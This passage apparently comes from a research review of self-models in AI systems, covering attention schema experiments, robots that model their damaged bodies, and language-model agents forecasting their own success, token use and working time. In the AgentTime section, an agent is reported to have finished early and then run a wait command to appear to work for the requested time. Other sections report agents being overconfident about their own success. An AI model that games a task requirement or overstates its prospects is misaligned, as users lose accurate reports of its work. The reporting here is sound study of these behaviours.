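Moving the marker at random is a fairer test than removing it, because the agent had never encountered an empty second grid. The agent still lost three-quarters of its tracking reward when the marker moved at random, and it caught 49 per cent of balls, down from 93 per cent.

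Piefke and colleagues trained separate networks to work out the spotlight's position from the marker, to find out what the marker had come to represent. A network given only the marker picked the right position out of 64 in 61 per cent of cases, compared with 1.6 per cent for guessing. Because the marker starts at the spotlight and moves down at the same rate, even a randomly moving marker allowed 40 per cent accuracy. The other 21 percentage points came from how the agent had learned to move the marker. A network that saw only the first grid was right 60 per cent of the time, and one that saw both grids was right 81 per cent.

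The marker showed only roughly where the spotlight was. When the spotlight was in a particular column, the marker could be in any of several. Yet an agent whose marker always matched the spotlight did no better, which suggests that a rough position was enough because the agent could get the rest from the first grid. The schema in Graziano's theory is also incomplete, but it leaves out the mechanisms of attention, whereas this marker left out part of the spotlight's position because the agent could get it elsewhere.

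Piefke and colleagues then trained agents at other noise levels, from none to 100 per cent. Randomising the marker harmed performance most at 50 per cent noise and much less at either extreme. They attribute this to how easily the agent can find the spotlight without the marker. At 100 per cent noise, everything outside the spotlight is black, so its position is obvious. As noise falls, more patches resemble the spotlight by chance. The probability that nine random pixels look like a spotlight is about 1 in 10,000 at 75 per cent noise, 2 per cent at 50 per cent noise, and 30 per cent at 25 per cent noise. Consistent with this, the marker improved estimates of the spotlight's position most at 25 per cent noise. With no noise, the spotlight is invisible but the ball is always visible, so an agent that starts with the spotlight on the ball can keep it there by copying the ball's movements.

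At 100 per cent noise, the marker still carried information about the spotlight, even though moving the marker at random barely affected the agent's performance. A researcher who had only decoded the marker might have concluded that the agent depended on it. Comparisons across noise levels are tentative because Piefke and colleagues trained only one agent at each level.

### Reading another agent's attention

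Attention schema theory also predicts that modelling one's own attention helps one understand the attention of others. In *Attention Schema in Neural Agents*, Liu, Bolotta and colleagues (2023) tested this prediction in teams of agents with transformer-style attention. In one game, GhostRun, each agent sees part of a grid, and the team loses points for every ghost in any member's view. In another, two agents clean a 13-by-13 maze as fast as they can.

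The study compared five designs. The simplest had attention but no model of it. Three others added a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, and placed it before, after or alongside attention. In the fifth, the recurrent network learned to predict the output of attention and controlled attention through a mask, which set some attention scores to zero and left the others unchanged. This design, which corresponds to an attention schema, did best in GhostRun.

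Liu and colleagues also tried versions of the schema that applied the mask to the agent's actions or to the output of attention. These worked less well than applying it to attention itself, which supports the idea that the benefit comes from controlling attention. But they call their results preliminary and describe the schema's advantage over the other designs as marginal. They also did not test whether the recurrent network could represent another agent's attention, so the teams may have improved only because each member controlled its own attention better.

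Farrell and colleagues tested this more directly with the picture-sorting networks described earlier. Each network has a transformer block with six attention heads. In the networks with a schema, the output of attention passes to a recurrent network, which feeds two sets of layers. One set predicts the network's final attention, and the other produces a mask like the one in Liu and colleagues' design.

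Some of these networks acted as senders. They sorted pictures while the experimenters recorded their attention scores, and the experimenters then shuffled a copy of each recording. Other networks acted as receivers, and had to learn to tell the real recordings from the shuffled ones. They had already learned to sort pictures, and the experimenters froze all but their last few layers, so they had to rely largely on what that earlier training had given them. Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy. The receivers' average accuracy, over 27 measurements in each condition, was:

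| | Receiver has a schema | Receiver has no schema |
|---|---|---|
| Sender has a schema | 80.9% | 70.6% |
| Sender has no schema | 54.6% | 52.8% |

Giving the sender a schema raised accuracy by about 22 percentage points on average, while giving the receiver one raised it by about 6. A schema in the receiver made little difference unless the sender had one too. So in this experiment, a schema mainly made a network's attention easier for other networks to read.

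The schema didn't make the networks better at sorting pictures. It also didn't help when Farrell and colleagues retrained them on a second picture-sorting task, so the extra components don't seem to help with learning new tasks in general.

The senders' large effect may have another explanation. The recordings from senders with a schema had already been through the mask, so some of their scores were zero, while the other senders had no mask. Shuffling a recording that contains a pattern of zeros may leave more obvious traces than shuffling one that doesn't, whether or not the sender has learned to predict its attention. Farrell and colleagues could check this by giving a mask to senders that make no such predictions. The receivers' task was also narrow. They had to recognise whether a pattern of attention was genuine, but never had to work out what the sender was attending to.

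Farrell and colleagues also had pairs of networks colour in a picture together. On each turn, both networks chose pixels without knowing what the other was about to choose, and they shared the reward

R = 0.5 n_new / (1 + 1.7 n_overlap)

where n_new is the number of newly coloured pixels and n_overlap is the number that both networks chose on that turn. Twenty new pixels with no overlap earn 10 points. With one overlapping pixel, the same twenty earn only 3.7, so it pays to anticipate the other network's choices.

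Averaged over training, pairs in which both networks had a schema earned 2.04, mixed pairs earned 1.91, and pairs without a schema earned 1.76. Overlap was only slightly lower in pairs with two schemas (54.5 pixels per picture) than in pairs without one (57.8).

In the mixed pairs, the network without a schema coloured more and more pixels as training went on, while its partner, which had one, coloured few. Farrell and colleagues infer that the schema made that partner easier to predict, so the other network could colour freely without hitting the same pixels. But a network that colours few pixels is easy to avoid even if its choices are unpredictable. Fixing the number of pixels that each network colours would help separate these explanations.

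Farrell and colleagues point out that being easy to read is useful among partners but probably a disadvantage against a competitor.

### Why self-prediction makes a network simpler

It may seem odd that learning to predict itself would make a network easier for others to read. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, offer an explanation. They trained networks to classify handwritten digits, small photographs or film reviews, and at the same time to predict some of their own activations. Training minimised the combined error

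L = w_c L_c + (w_s / n) Σ (âᵢ − aᵢ)²

where L_c is the classification error, aᵢ is one of *n* activations, âᵢ is the network's prediction of it, and w_c and w_s set the importance of the two tasks.

The activations and the predictions both depend on the network's weights, so training can reduce the second term either by improving the predictions or by making the activations easier to predict. Suppose a neuron's activation varies between 0 and 10, and the prediction is typically wrong by 2, which adds 4 to the squared error. If training halves the activation's range and the prediction error shrinks in proportion, the squared error falls to 1, even though the network is no better at predicting. A constant activation would be the easiest to predict but useless for classification, so the first term limits how much training can simplify the activations.

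Premakumar and colleagues measured complexity in two ways. They measured the spread of the weights in the final layer; a narrower spread means more weights are close to zero. They also estimated the real log canonical threshold, which is roughly the number of dimensions a network effectively uses and can be much smaller than its number of weights. Before measuring, they removed the outputs that made the self-predictions, so that they compared networks of the same structure.

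Self-prediction made networks simpler by both measures on all three tasks. In general, the more training emphasized self-prediction, the lower the threshold. Accuracy mostly stayed the same or fell slightly, although it rose a little for film reviews. Some of the smallest digit networks failed to learn their main task when training emphasized self-prediction too much.

Machine learning researchers call this pressure towards simpler solutions regularisation. It could explain why the sender's schema mattered more than the receiver's in Farrell and colleagues' experiment. If a network's attention becomes more regular when the network learns to predict it, that attention should be easier for other networks to learn about, whether or not they have schemas themselves. Regularisation would also explain why a schema could have this effect without making a network better at sorting pictures.

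The connection between the two experiments is an inference. Premakumar and colleagues didn't test whether other networks could predict their simplified ones more easily, and Farrell and colleagues didn't measure how complex their networks were. Neither group compared self-prediction with ordinary regularisation, which penalises large weights directly. If ordinary regularisation made networks just as easy for other networks to predict, self-prediction would be only one of several ways to do so.

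### An attention schema inside a transformer

*Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)* (Saxena, Jurado Ruiz and colleagues, 2025) added a module to the attention mechanism of a standard transformer. The module compresses the scores from which an attention head calculates its weights, matches the result to the nearest entries in a learned "codebook" of patterns, rebuilds the scores from those entries, and adds the rebuilt scores to the originals. Because the codebook is limited, the module has to represent the network's attention using a fixed set of patterns.

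On picture classification, the networks with ASAC learned faster than ordinary transformers with nearly the same number of parameters, and generally became more accurate. Saxena and colleagues also trained networks on several tasks at once, with a label to indicate which task applied to each picture. They tried three ways of supplying this label to the ASAC networks. The best of the three gave these results:

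| Pictures | Ordinary transformer | Best ASAC version |
|---|---|---|
| Triangles made of dots | 78.66% | 96.71% |
| Coloured shapes, with questions about them | 63.15% | 73.23% |
| Everyday objects and house numbers | 85.94% | 86.58% |
| Handwritten digits | 96.78% | 97.35% |
| Eye disease | 83.44% | 83.46% |

The gain on triangles is large, but most of the others are small. Choosing the best of three versions for each row also favours ASAC. On eye disease, the other two versions scored 75.60 and 79.32 per cent, well below the ordinary transformer.

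The module gave mixed protection against adversarial attacks, which are small changes to a picture meant to make a network misclassify it. Networks with ASAC did better than ordinary transformers on all four sets of pictures when the attack altered the picture in many small steps. They did worse on one set when the attack altered it in a single step, whatever the strength of the attack, and on two others when the single-step attack was strong.

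Saxena and colleagues also added the module to the last layer of DistilBERT, a small language model. Accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another rose from 58.7 to 62.4 per cent. The difference in rating how similar two sentences are was too small to distinguish from chance. They report that the comparison model's last layer started from random weights, while the ASAC version's last layer kept its pretrained weights, which alone could account for some of the gain.

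It is also debatable whether this module is an attention schema. It reconstructs scores that the network has just computed, and doesn't forecast where attention will go next. Saxena and colleagues point out that the network used different codebook entries for everyday objects and house numbers, but similar ones for the various eye diseases. This shows that the codebook distinguishes between kinds of picture, but a compressed code could do that without modelling attention. They didn't test a similar module elsewhere in the network, which would have helped show whether it matters that the module describes attention.

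### A self-model or a useful input

An agent has to be able to update a self-model as well as use it. Wilterson and Graziano's agents used the second grid, but the game's software updated it, always correctly. The grid was therefore more like an external instrument than a self-model.

Wilterson and Graziano argue that the agents learned the rest of the model themselves. To play well, an agent has to learn how the spotlight responds to its actions and how the spotlight's position affects what it can see and earn. They suggest that if one could extract this information and put it into words, the agent would describe, besides the ball and the paddle, something that it can direct and without which the ball is effectively invisible. This is plausible, but they infer it from the agents' performance and didn't look for such a model inside the networks.

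Piefke and colleagues' marker is a better candidate for a schema, because the agent had to keep it up to date. But this agent had no memory, and the marker was one of the few things that carried over from one step to the next. It may have worked like a finger that keeps a reader's place on a page. The marker could still be a schema, since such a finger does represent where the reader's attention is, but the agent may have mainly needed somewhere to store information. Piefke and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with a memory might have less use for the marker.

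A stronger test would make the schema wrong in a known way. Suppose the spotlight is on the ball but the second grid shows the spotlight two columns too far to the left. An agent that treats the grid as information about its spotlight should move the spotlight two columns to the right and lose the ball. An agent that uses the grid in some other way might play badly, but it shouldn't make that particular error. Blanking the grid or randomising the marker shows that the agent needs the input, but not what the input represents to the agent. Neither group reports a test with a consistently wrong schema.

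Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, built agents with a self-model, a component that receives information about the agent's workspace, memory and intended actions. Disabling it left the agents' task performance largely intact, but their confidence no longer indicated whether they were right. This effect is more specific than a general collapse in performance, which the loss of any important input could cause. However, it follows partly from the design, since the agents' confidence ratings depended on the self-model.

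Phua also found that agents with both a workspace and a self-model withstood internal noise much better than agents with only a workspace, but remained just as robust in a version of the test with the self-model switched off. Some other difference in their structure or training must therefore have made them more robust. Any experiment that adds a schema along with other components, as Farrell and colleagues' did with the mask, could likewise show a benefit that doesn't come from the schema.

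### From toy agents to larger systems

Five agents are enough to support Wilterson and Graziano's narrow claim. The agents varied little, and the gap in tracking scores between training with and without the schema was about 3.1 points, so a sixth agent trained the same way would very probably give the same result. But all five used the same type of network, game and training. Adding more agents of the same kind would make the estimate for that set-up more precise, but wouldn't show whether the effect occurs in other networks. Piefke and colleagues' experiment is more useful for that, because it produced a similar result with a different learning method and no memory, although it used nearly the same game.

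The benefit may well shrink as networks grow. In both versions of the ball game, the schema helped because the agent had trouble working out where its spotlight was. A larger network might do this without help. It might also learn its own model of attention during training, and adding another would then achieve little.

Attention in larger systems is much harder to track than a square on a grid. Each of the six heads in Farrell and colleagues' networks compares 257 positions with one another, producing about 66,000 scores per picture. Human attention can also change in strength, divide between several things, or turn to sounds and memories. A system that needs to control something this complicated could benefit more from a simplified model than Wilterson and Graziano's agents did from the second grid.

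Saxena and colleagues come closest to testing this, but the transformers they trained from scratch had only four to six layers, and they left large language models to future work. A more informative experiment would be to train networks of increasing size on one task, with and without a schema, and measure whether the gap between the two versions widens or closes as size increases.

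## Robots and software agents that update a model of their own condition

In the ball game, the attention schema started out correct, and nothing happened to the agent that would have made it wrong. But a robot's body changes as motors wear out, grippers bend and legs break off, and a controller still using a model of the old body will send commands that no longer work. An engineer can therefore damage a robot on purpose and see whether its self-model updates to match.

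### Learning a body by moving it

Bongard, Zykov and Lipson built a four-legged robot that had to work out its own shape (*Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling*, 2006). The robot had eight motorised joints and could sense their angles and how far its body tilted. Its software had information about the robot's parts but not how they fitted together.

The robot began by performing an action and recording what its sensors detected. The software then built a set of body models, each a small simulated robot, and adjusted them until they roughly reproduced the recordings. Several different models usually fitted, so the software searched for the action for which their predictions differed most, and the robot performed that action next. The software then replaced the models that had predicted badly with variants of the better ones. After 16 actions, it took the best model, searched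 in simulation for a way to make it walk, and ran the result on the real robot.

Suppose three models remain. If the robot lifts its left front leg, they predict that its body will tilt by 5, 5 and 6 degrees. If it swings its right hind leg, they predict 2, 9 and 15 degrees. One way to measure disagreement is the variance of the *m* predictions,

D = (1/m) Σ (ŷₖ − ȳ)²

where ŷₖ is the prediction of model *k* and ȳ is the average. D is about 0.2 for the front leg and 28 for the hind leg. Lifting the front leg would teach the robot almost nothing, because whatever happened would count for or against all three models together. If it swings the hind leg and tilts by 10 degrees, only the model that predicted 9 still looks plausible.

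Choosing the actions for which the candidate models' predictions differed most gave more accurate models than choosing the same number of actions at random. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the sensor readings stopped matching the model. The software revised the model to fit the new readings and then found a different gait, without a plan prepared in advance for that damage.

A robot that recovers from damage does not necessarily have a self-model. *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) distinguishes self-modelling from control adaptation, in which the robot looks for actions that work without first identifying what has happened to its body. For example, a robot could learn to limp by trial and error. Control adaptation often depends on the damaged robot still moving much like the simulation of the intact one. Self-modelling can cope with very large changes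 but needs more data.

Testing which model of its body is correct can be risky for a damaged robot, since the most informative action might also break a cracked joint. *Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots* (2025) describes a method that avoids such experiments. The robot walks with the gait designed for its healthy body while a motion sensor records the result. A physics engine simulates how the robot would move with various kinds of damage, and the software uses these simulations to identify which limbs are missing or faulty. The method needs no camera, but it represents the body as a list of ones and zeros grouped by leg, so it can recognise only the kinds of damage that such a list can express.

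These self-models improve control, but they don't enable the robot to report its condition. Bongard's robot used its model to plan a gait but could not report that a leg was short. Anyone who wanted to know what the model showed about the robot's body had to inspect the software.

### Body models learned from images

Lipson's group later used cameras to build self-models. In *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2022) trained a network to predict whether a robot's body occupies a given point in space at given joint angles. A planner can check many points this way to find out whether a movement would hit a table. The model was accurate to about 1 per cent of the workspace, or roughly a centimetre in a space one metre across. It also allowed the robot to detect, locate and recover from damage. In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*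 (2025), Hu, Lin and Lipson reduced the input to brief video of the robot moving, and again reported recovery from damage.

Other groups have made these models more detailed. The method in *Self-Modeling Robots by Photographing* (2025) learns the shape, movement and surface texture of each robot link from joint angles and photographs, without depth measurements.

A model that produces accurate images of a robot may still be wrong about its joints, because slightly different joint positions can produce nearly the same images. *Analytic Robot Self-Model* (Chen and Tan, 2026) describes a method that uses images and joint readings to learn what the robot looks like and which parts move together, then separately uses a small number of measured positions of the end of the arm to locate the joint axes. On a real six-axis arm, the model predicted the position of the end of the arm with a median error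 of 6.4 millimetres, while a calibrated model based on the arm's nominal dimensions was off by 11.7 millimetres. The robot still used feedback from external markers when reaching for things.

Keeping errors to a few millimetres also requires clear images. In *Robust Visual Embodiment*, Rezvani, Mahmood and Chhabra (2025) added blur and two kinds of image noise to the input of existing systems and found that this worsened body-shape prediction, movement planning and damage recovery. They restored nearly all of the lost performance by cleaning up the images while preserving the robot's outline, and by separating the robot from cluttered backgrounds. Image quality matters particularly for damage detection, because a dirty lens can make an undamaged arm look bent.

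*Self Model for Embodied Artificial Intelligence* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale from L0 (no self-model) to L5 (full self-awareness). A robot with a fixed model of its body is at L1, and one that keeps the model up to date through its own actions is at L2. The step from L1 to L2 is the useful part of the scale here, because even a very accurate L1 model becomes a liability as soon as the body changes. The upper levels involve social identity and the robot's own purposes, which are much harder to test than its response to losing a leg.

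### Telling self from non-self by movement

All these methods assume that the robot knows which sensor readings or which part of the image to treat as its body. It can find out by moving and seeing what moves with it. Jiang and colleagues include this in their design by comparing the predicted and actual results of each action, much as in the comparator account described earlier.

*Towards a Brain Inspired Model of Self-Awareness for Sociable Agents*, by Subagdja and Tan, describes two earlier robots that applied the idea to mirrors. Stoytchev's robot made random movements, known as motor babbling, and learned the usual delay between sending a command and seeing something move. It could then classify whatever moved after that delay as itself, including its own reflection. Hart and Scassellati's robot went further by using its self-model to relate its current movements to the reflection.

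Timing works because coincidences don't last. Suppose that a passer-by has a 20 per cent chance of starting to move within the right interval after any one command. The chance of matching eight separate commands is

0.2⁸ ≈ 0.000003

or about 3 in a million. The robot's own arm should match nearly every time.

The method has several weaknesses:

- **Delays.** If the robot has learned a delay of 1 second and accepts anything between 0.9 and 1.1 seconds, a slow camera that adds 0.3 seconds will make it reject its own arm. Accepting a wider range fixes this but lets in more coincidences.
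- **Imitators.** A second robot that watches the first and copies it will usually be late, so the first can reject it. But it will pass if it receives the same commands at the same time, or if the movements are regular enough to anticipate. Irregular movements defeat anticipation but do nothing about shared commands.
- **Objects in contact.** A box moves when the robot pushes it, with the same delay as the hand. The robot has to let go and move again to discover that the box isn't part of its body. If it never lets go of a tool, movement alone gives it no reason to exclude the tool.

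A reflection also moves on command, so a robot that relies only on timing can't distinguish it from an arm. To work out that the reflection shows a body located somewhere else, the robot needs a model of that body and of the mirror. The mirror test used on animals therefore requires more than matching movements. The experimenter puts a mark where the animal can see it only in the mirror, and watches whether the animal touches its own body. Jiang and colleagues list a humanoid robot that passed a mirror recognition test in 2021. Such a robot has connected the image to its body well enough to act on it, but engineers can build that connection for this one purpose, so a pass is weak evidence of any other kind of self-knowledge.

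Damage makes the sorting harder. When a leg stops responding to commands, the mismatch could mean that the leg isn't part of the robot or that the robot has changed. The software in Bongard's robot always assumed the second and revised its body model. A robot that used only timing would classify the leg as not its own. A robot that used both methods would need some way to choose between the two explanations, such as repeating the command and checking whether the same error returns. The error will return every time if a motor is broken, but probably not if a person shoved the leg.

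### Removing a self-model or a workspace

A robot's body model and planner work so closely together that it is hard to isolate what the model contributes. Phua built small simulated agents whose workspace and self-model could be switched off separately after training. The agents moved around a grid and learned by copying a program that already knew the right actions. For each main comparison, Phua trained 20 agents from different random starting points.

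In the self-model experiment, an agent saw a faint cue, moved to one of two places to indicate which cue it had seen, and on half the trials could bet on its answer or decline. It gained a point if it won the bet and lost a point otherwise. Phua measured the quality of the confidence behind these bets with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

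With the self-model, the agents were right 88.5 per cent of the time and their AUROC was 0.92. Without it, they were right 88.2 per cent of the time, but their AUROC fell to 0.50 and they gave nearly the same confidence, about 0.54, whatever they had seen.

The agents' design explains much of this result. Their confidence depended on the self-model, while the part that chose actions read the workspace directly. The experiment shows that a machine can perform a task well even when its confidence doesn't indicate whether it is right. It doesn't show that reliable confidence requires a separate self-model, since an engineer could have connected confidence to the workspace instead.

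In a more informative control test, Phua left the self-model on but removed the workspace it monitored. AUROC fell to 0.49, again no better than guessing, because the self-model had no information apart from what the workspace supplied.

The workspace experiment gave agents two cues to remember and report at different times. Phua sent the cues only through the workspace, which normally had four slots. An episode counted as a success if both reports were correct:

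| Workspace slots | Successful episodes |
|---|---|
| 4 | 99.5% |
| 2 | 28.1% |
| 0 | 0.0% |

The zero in the last row was inevitable because these agents never received the cues in a usable form. The agents in the middle row had two slots for two cues, but other items took up space too. When Phua showed distracting items after a cue, a four-slot workspace kept the cue through four of them, while a two-slot workspace had lost it by the second. Global workspace theory predicts this displacement, although here a fixed rule overwrote old contents and items did not compete for a place.

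A workspace without a self-model also made agents vulnerable to noise, because the workspace passed the noise on to everything that read from it. Noise of only 4 per cent of the normal signal strength cut these agents' accuracy from 100 to 75 per cent.

### Forecasting success on long tasks

Phua's agents learned to judge their answers because training rewarded them for it. Language-model agents can give a confidence estimate when asked, without any such training. The coding agent rewriting the date parser, for example, could give itself an 80 per cent chance of finishing the job. If such forecasts were reliable, the user could let the agent continue when the forecast was high and step in when it was low.

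Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked for such forecasts on 100 difficult programming tasks from a benchmark called SWE-bench Pro. The average estimates were:

| Model | A quarter of the way through | Halfway | Three-quarters | Finished | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 22% |
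| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 27% |

The models' confidence fell as they worked, which made their estimates seem more realistic, and then rose again at the end. But the drop was little help in predicting which runs would fail. GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 lost confidence about as quickly on runs that succeeded as on runs that failed. At the three-quarter mark, their AUROCs were 0.53 and 0.52, barely better than guessing. Claude's average estimate at the halfway point was only 10 points too high, but a forecaster could do as well by giving the same sensible number for every task.

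The jump at the end probably comes from the information each forecaster had. Kaddour and colleagues got the estimates from a separate copy of the model. During the task, that copy received the work so far, including the wrong turns. Afterwards it received only the task, the finished code and the surrounding files, and finished code tends to look plausible. Prompting the copy to look for bugs before giving a number reduced the overconfidence. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this lowered the estimates for good and bad code by about the same amount, so the model became more cautious but no better at spotting failures.

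This arrangement also limits what we can learn from the study about self-monitoring. A fresh copy reading a log has no access to what the first copy was computing when it wrote the code, so it is closer to a colleague with the same training than to an agent monitoring itself.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked the working agent itself to forecast whether it would succeed. Ten models attempted 499 programming tasks from an easier benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls each, and gave a forecast after every call. All ten were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more confident as they worked, whereas Kaddour and colleagues found the opposite with Claude Opus 4.5. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the disagreement may have nothing to do with who gave the forecast. Running both methods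 on the same attempts would test whether it does.

Early on, the Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks that they went on to solve, and their AUROC improved. Their confidence then rose slowly on the tasks they were failing as well, and the improvement disappeared. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling success from failure at the end than after their first step. Models that used extended reasoning did no better than those that didn't.

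Barkan and colleagues also tested whether models act on their forecasts. They offered each model a series of nine programming contracts, chosen so that it could complete about half. Each success earned a dollar and each failure lost a dollar. A model that accepts every contract breaks even on average, however well it can predict which ones it will complete. If it accepts only the 50 out of 100 that it rates most likely to succeed, and completes 30 of them, it makes $10.

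Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept fewer contracts. By the fifth contract it was accepting about half, and its profits rose, although it had become no better at telling good contracts from bad. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly everything and made almost no profit. In general, the models' choices were reasonable given the chances of success they stated, which is some evidence that these estimates are connected to whatever guides their decisions. It doesn't show that the estimates or the decisions come from a model examining its own state, since a model could base both on how hard the task looks.

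### Training an agent to expect failure

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to state at every step how likely it was to complete the whole task. The main reward for a forecast *c* was

r = 1 − (c − Y)²

where Y is 1 if the attempt eventually succeeded and 0 if it failed. If the true chance of success is *p*, the average reward is

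1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

which is highest when the forecast equals *p*. An agent with a 30 per cent chance earns 0.79 on average for saying 30 per cent and only 0.43 for saying 90, so bluffing doesn't pay.

In a simulated household where the agent had to find and move objects, training cut its calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12, and it completed as many tasks as before. Calibration error is the average gap between an agent's stated confidence and how often it succeeds when it states that confidence.

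Hathidara found that some of the apparent skill in forecasts over a whole attempt comes from how long the attempt has lasted, since long attempts tend to fail. On recorded attempts in two of three environments, a simple formula that used only the step number and the length of the output did at least as well as the trained agent. After Hathidara controlled for these two factors, a real but smaller signal remained. When Hathidara compared several attempts at the same task, the agent had trouble predicting which would succeed. It had mainly learned to recognise from the start which tasks it would fail.

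That is still a kind of self-knowledge, because a stronger model would fail at different tasks. But it concerns the agent's general abilities, so an agent could have it and still not notice that its current attempt went wrong three steps ago, which is what the user with the billing program needs to know.

### Keeping track of tokens and time

A coding agent also has to manage its use of tokens and time, since tokens cost money and fill the context window, and users set deadlines. Token use and time are easier to study than success because an experimenter can measure them exactly.

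Software agents are poor at predicting, before they start a task, how many tokens it will take. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), eight models inspected 500 programming tasks and estimated the tokens they would need. The highest correlation between estimated and actual use was 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, so those estimates accounted for about 15 per cent of the variation. Every model tended to underestimate. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 used more than twice as many tokens on the forecast as on the task.

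An agent should be able to improve its estimate once it is under way. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, recorded complete runs, replayed them to the same model one turn at a time, and asked for a range that would contain the remaining cost. The model could also declare the task impossible. A range scored nothing if it missed, and otherwise scored

1 − (width of the range / true remaining cost)

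with a minimum of zero. If 1,000 tokens remain, a range of 800 to 1,200 scores 0.6 and a range of 300 to 1,700 scores nothing. On programming tasks, the results were:

| Model | Tasks solved | Ranges containing the true cost | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.9% | 30.3% | 0.160 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.8% | 22.3% | 0.130 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.8% | 23.2% | 0.112 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 57.8% | 44.3% | 0.115 |
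| Qwen3 235B | 33.3% | 6.5% | 0.021 |

GPT-5.2 Instant was right most often but scored lower than Claude Opus 4.7 because its ranges were wider. None of the models did well, even though Lin and colleagues told them at each turn how much they had already spent. The models had difficulty judging how much work was left.

The models also predicted failure late. On runs that eventually failed, they still mostly rated success as possible after using 60 per cent of the budget, and typically warned of failure only in the last fifth. Stopping a run when the model rated success as impossible still saved 28 to 64 per cent of the tokens spent on failed runs, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

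Controlling costs may not require an agent to forecast its own token use. *TokenCast* (2026) describes a separate program that forecasts an agent's remaining token use from the record of its run so far, without querying the model. In replayed runs, using these forecasts to control the budget saved 21.3 per cent of tokens while completing as many runs. An agent that accurately forecasts its own token use may likewise be relying only on its log.

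More recent models can be much better at keeping to time. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) told agents to work on a task for a set period, from about a minute to 60 hours, and measured when they stopped. The agents could check a clock, and the 222 tasks included programming, computer use and research.

| Model | Typical miss | Within 5% of the requested time | Increase in working time when asked for 16 times as long |
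|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2.86-fold | 4% | 1.9 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.77-fold | 39% | 5.0 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.18-fold | 63% | 12.1 times |

When asked to work for an hour, Fable typically worked for about 21 minutes or nearly three hours, and Astra for about 51 or 71 minutes. Fable mostly worked for as long as the task seemed to need, largely regardless of the request, except on open-ended work where there was always something left to improve. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also swapped the two models' agent software on a smaller set of tasks. This made much less difference than switching models.

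An agent can stop on time without working until the end. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko reviewed 158 of Astra's runs and found 14 in which it appeared to finish early and then ran a command to wait until the period was over. Being able to stop on time didn't guarantee good forecasts either. When asked beforehand how long a task would take, the agents tended to guess too high, whereas the models in the token study had guessed too low.

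The agents also had to estimate how long a finished run had taken. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko removed the time information from the record, the typical error grew by a factor of five for Sol, two and a half for Astra and nearly two for Fable. Much of the agents' accuracy therefore came from timestamps and clock readings, which anyone else with the record could have used.

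## What language models hold available for report

Researchers have to look at a language model's activations to find out whether it uses information about its own processing as well as what is in its log. Most of what the activations contain never appears in the model's output. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues looked for the part of the activations that a model could put into words if asked.

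Researchers report that only a small part of a language model's internal activity is available for the model to report, that this part also carries the unspoken steps of the model's reasoning, and that the model can do most routine work without it. They therefore compare it to a global workspace. Most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### The Jacobian lens

A person can think about spiders while talking about something else, and could mention them if asked. Gurnee and colleagues therefore wanted to find activations that make a model more likely to use a word across contexts, now or later, not just in one particular sentence.

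Their method starts with a small change to the residual stream *h* at layer ℓ and position *t*. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final layer's vector at that position and, through attention, at later positions *t′*. The Jacobian is the matrix of rates at which each number in the final vector changes with each number in the earlier one. For each layer, they calculated

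J_ℓ = average of (∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t)

over all positions *t*, all positions *t′* from *t* onwards, and 1,000 texts. Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ estimates what it typically contributes to the final layer. The model's own output step then turns the result into a probability for every token:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here norm rescales the vector, W_U converts it into one score per token, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. This method, called the Jacobian lens or J-lens, gives researchers a readable list of words ranked by probability.

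The averaging matters because a single text can be misleading. Suppose a nudge in some direction raises the score for "spider" by 3, 2 and 4 in three texts, and the score for "eight" by 6, 0 and 0. In the first text, which is about legs, the direction seems to represent "eight". On average, though, it raises "spider" by 3 and "eight" by only 2, so "spider" ranks first.

An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J_ℓ and treats every layer as if it already used the final layer's format. This works fairly well in late layers and badly in earlier ones. The tuned lens, another older method, learns to predict the model's output from each layer, and tends to show the final answer without the intermediate steps. On a question about the colour of a planet, it gave "red" from 38% of the way through the model onwards, while the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The J-lens was worse than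 both older methods at predicting the next token through most of the network, but better at finding intermediate steps.

Nanda's explanation, in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), is that a tiny nudge changes what the model is likely to write without triggering the associations a concept usually brings, while a method that learns to predict the output picks up those associations too. Nanda leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team and wrote the review at Anthropic's invitation.

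J-lens readouts are mostly noise in the first third of the network. From about layer 38 to layer 92 they contain concepts that persist across several tokens, and in the last few layers they switch to the next token. Gurnee and colleagues call the middle band the workspace layers.

### The J-space

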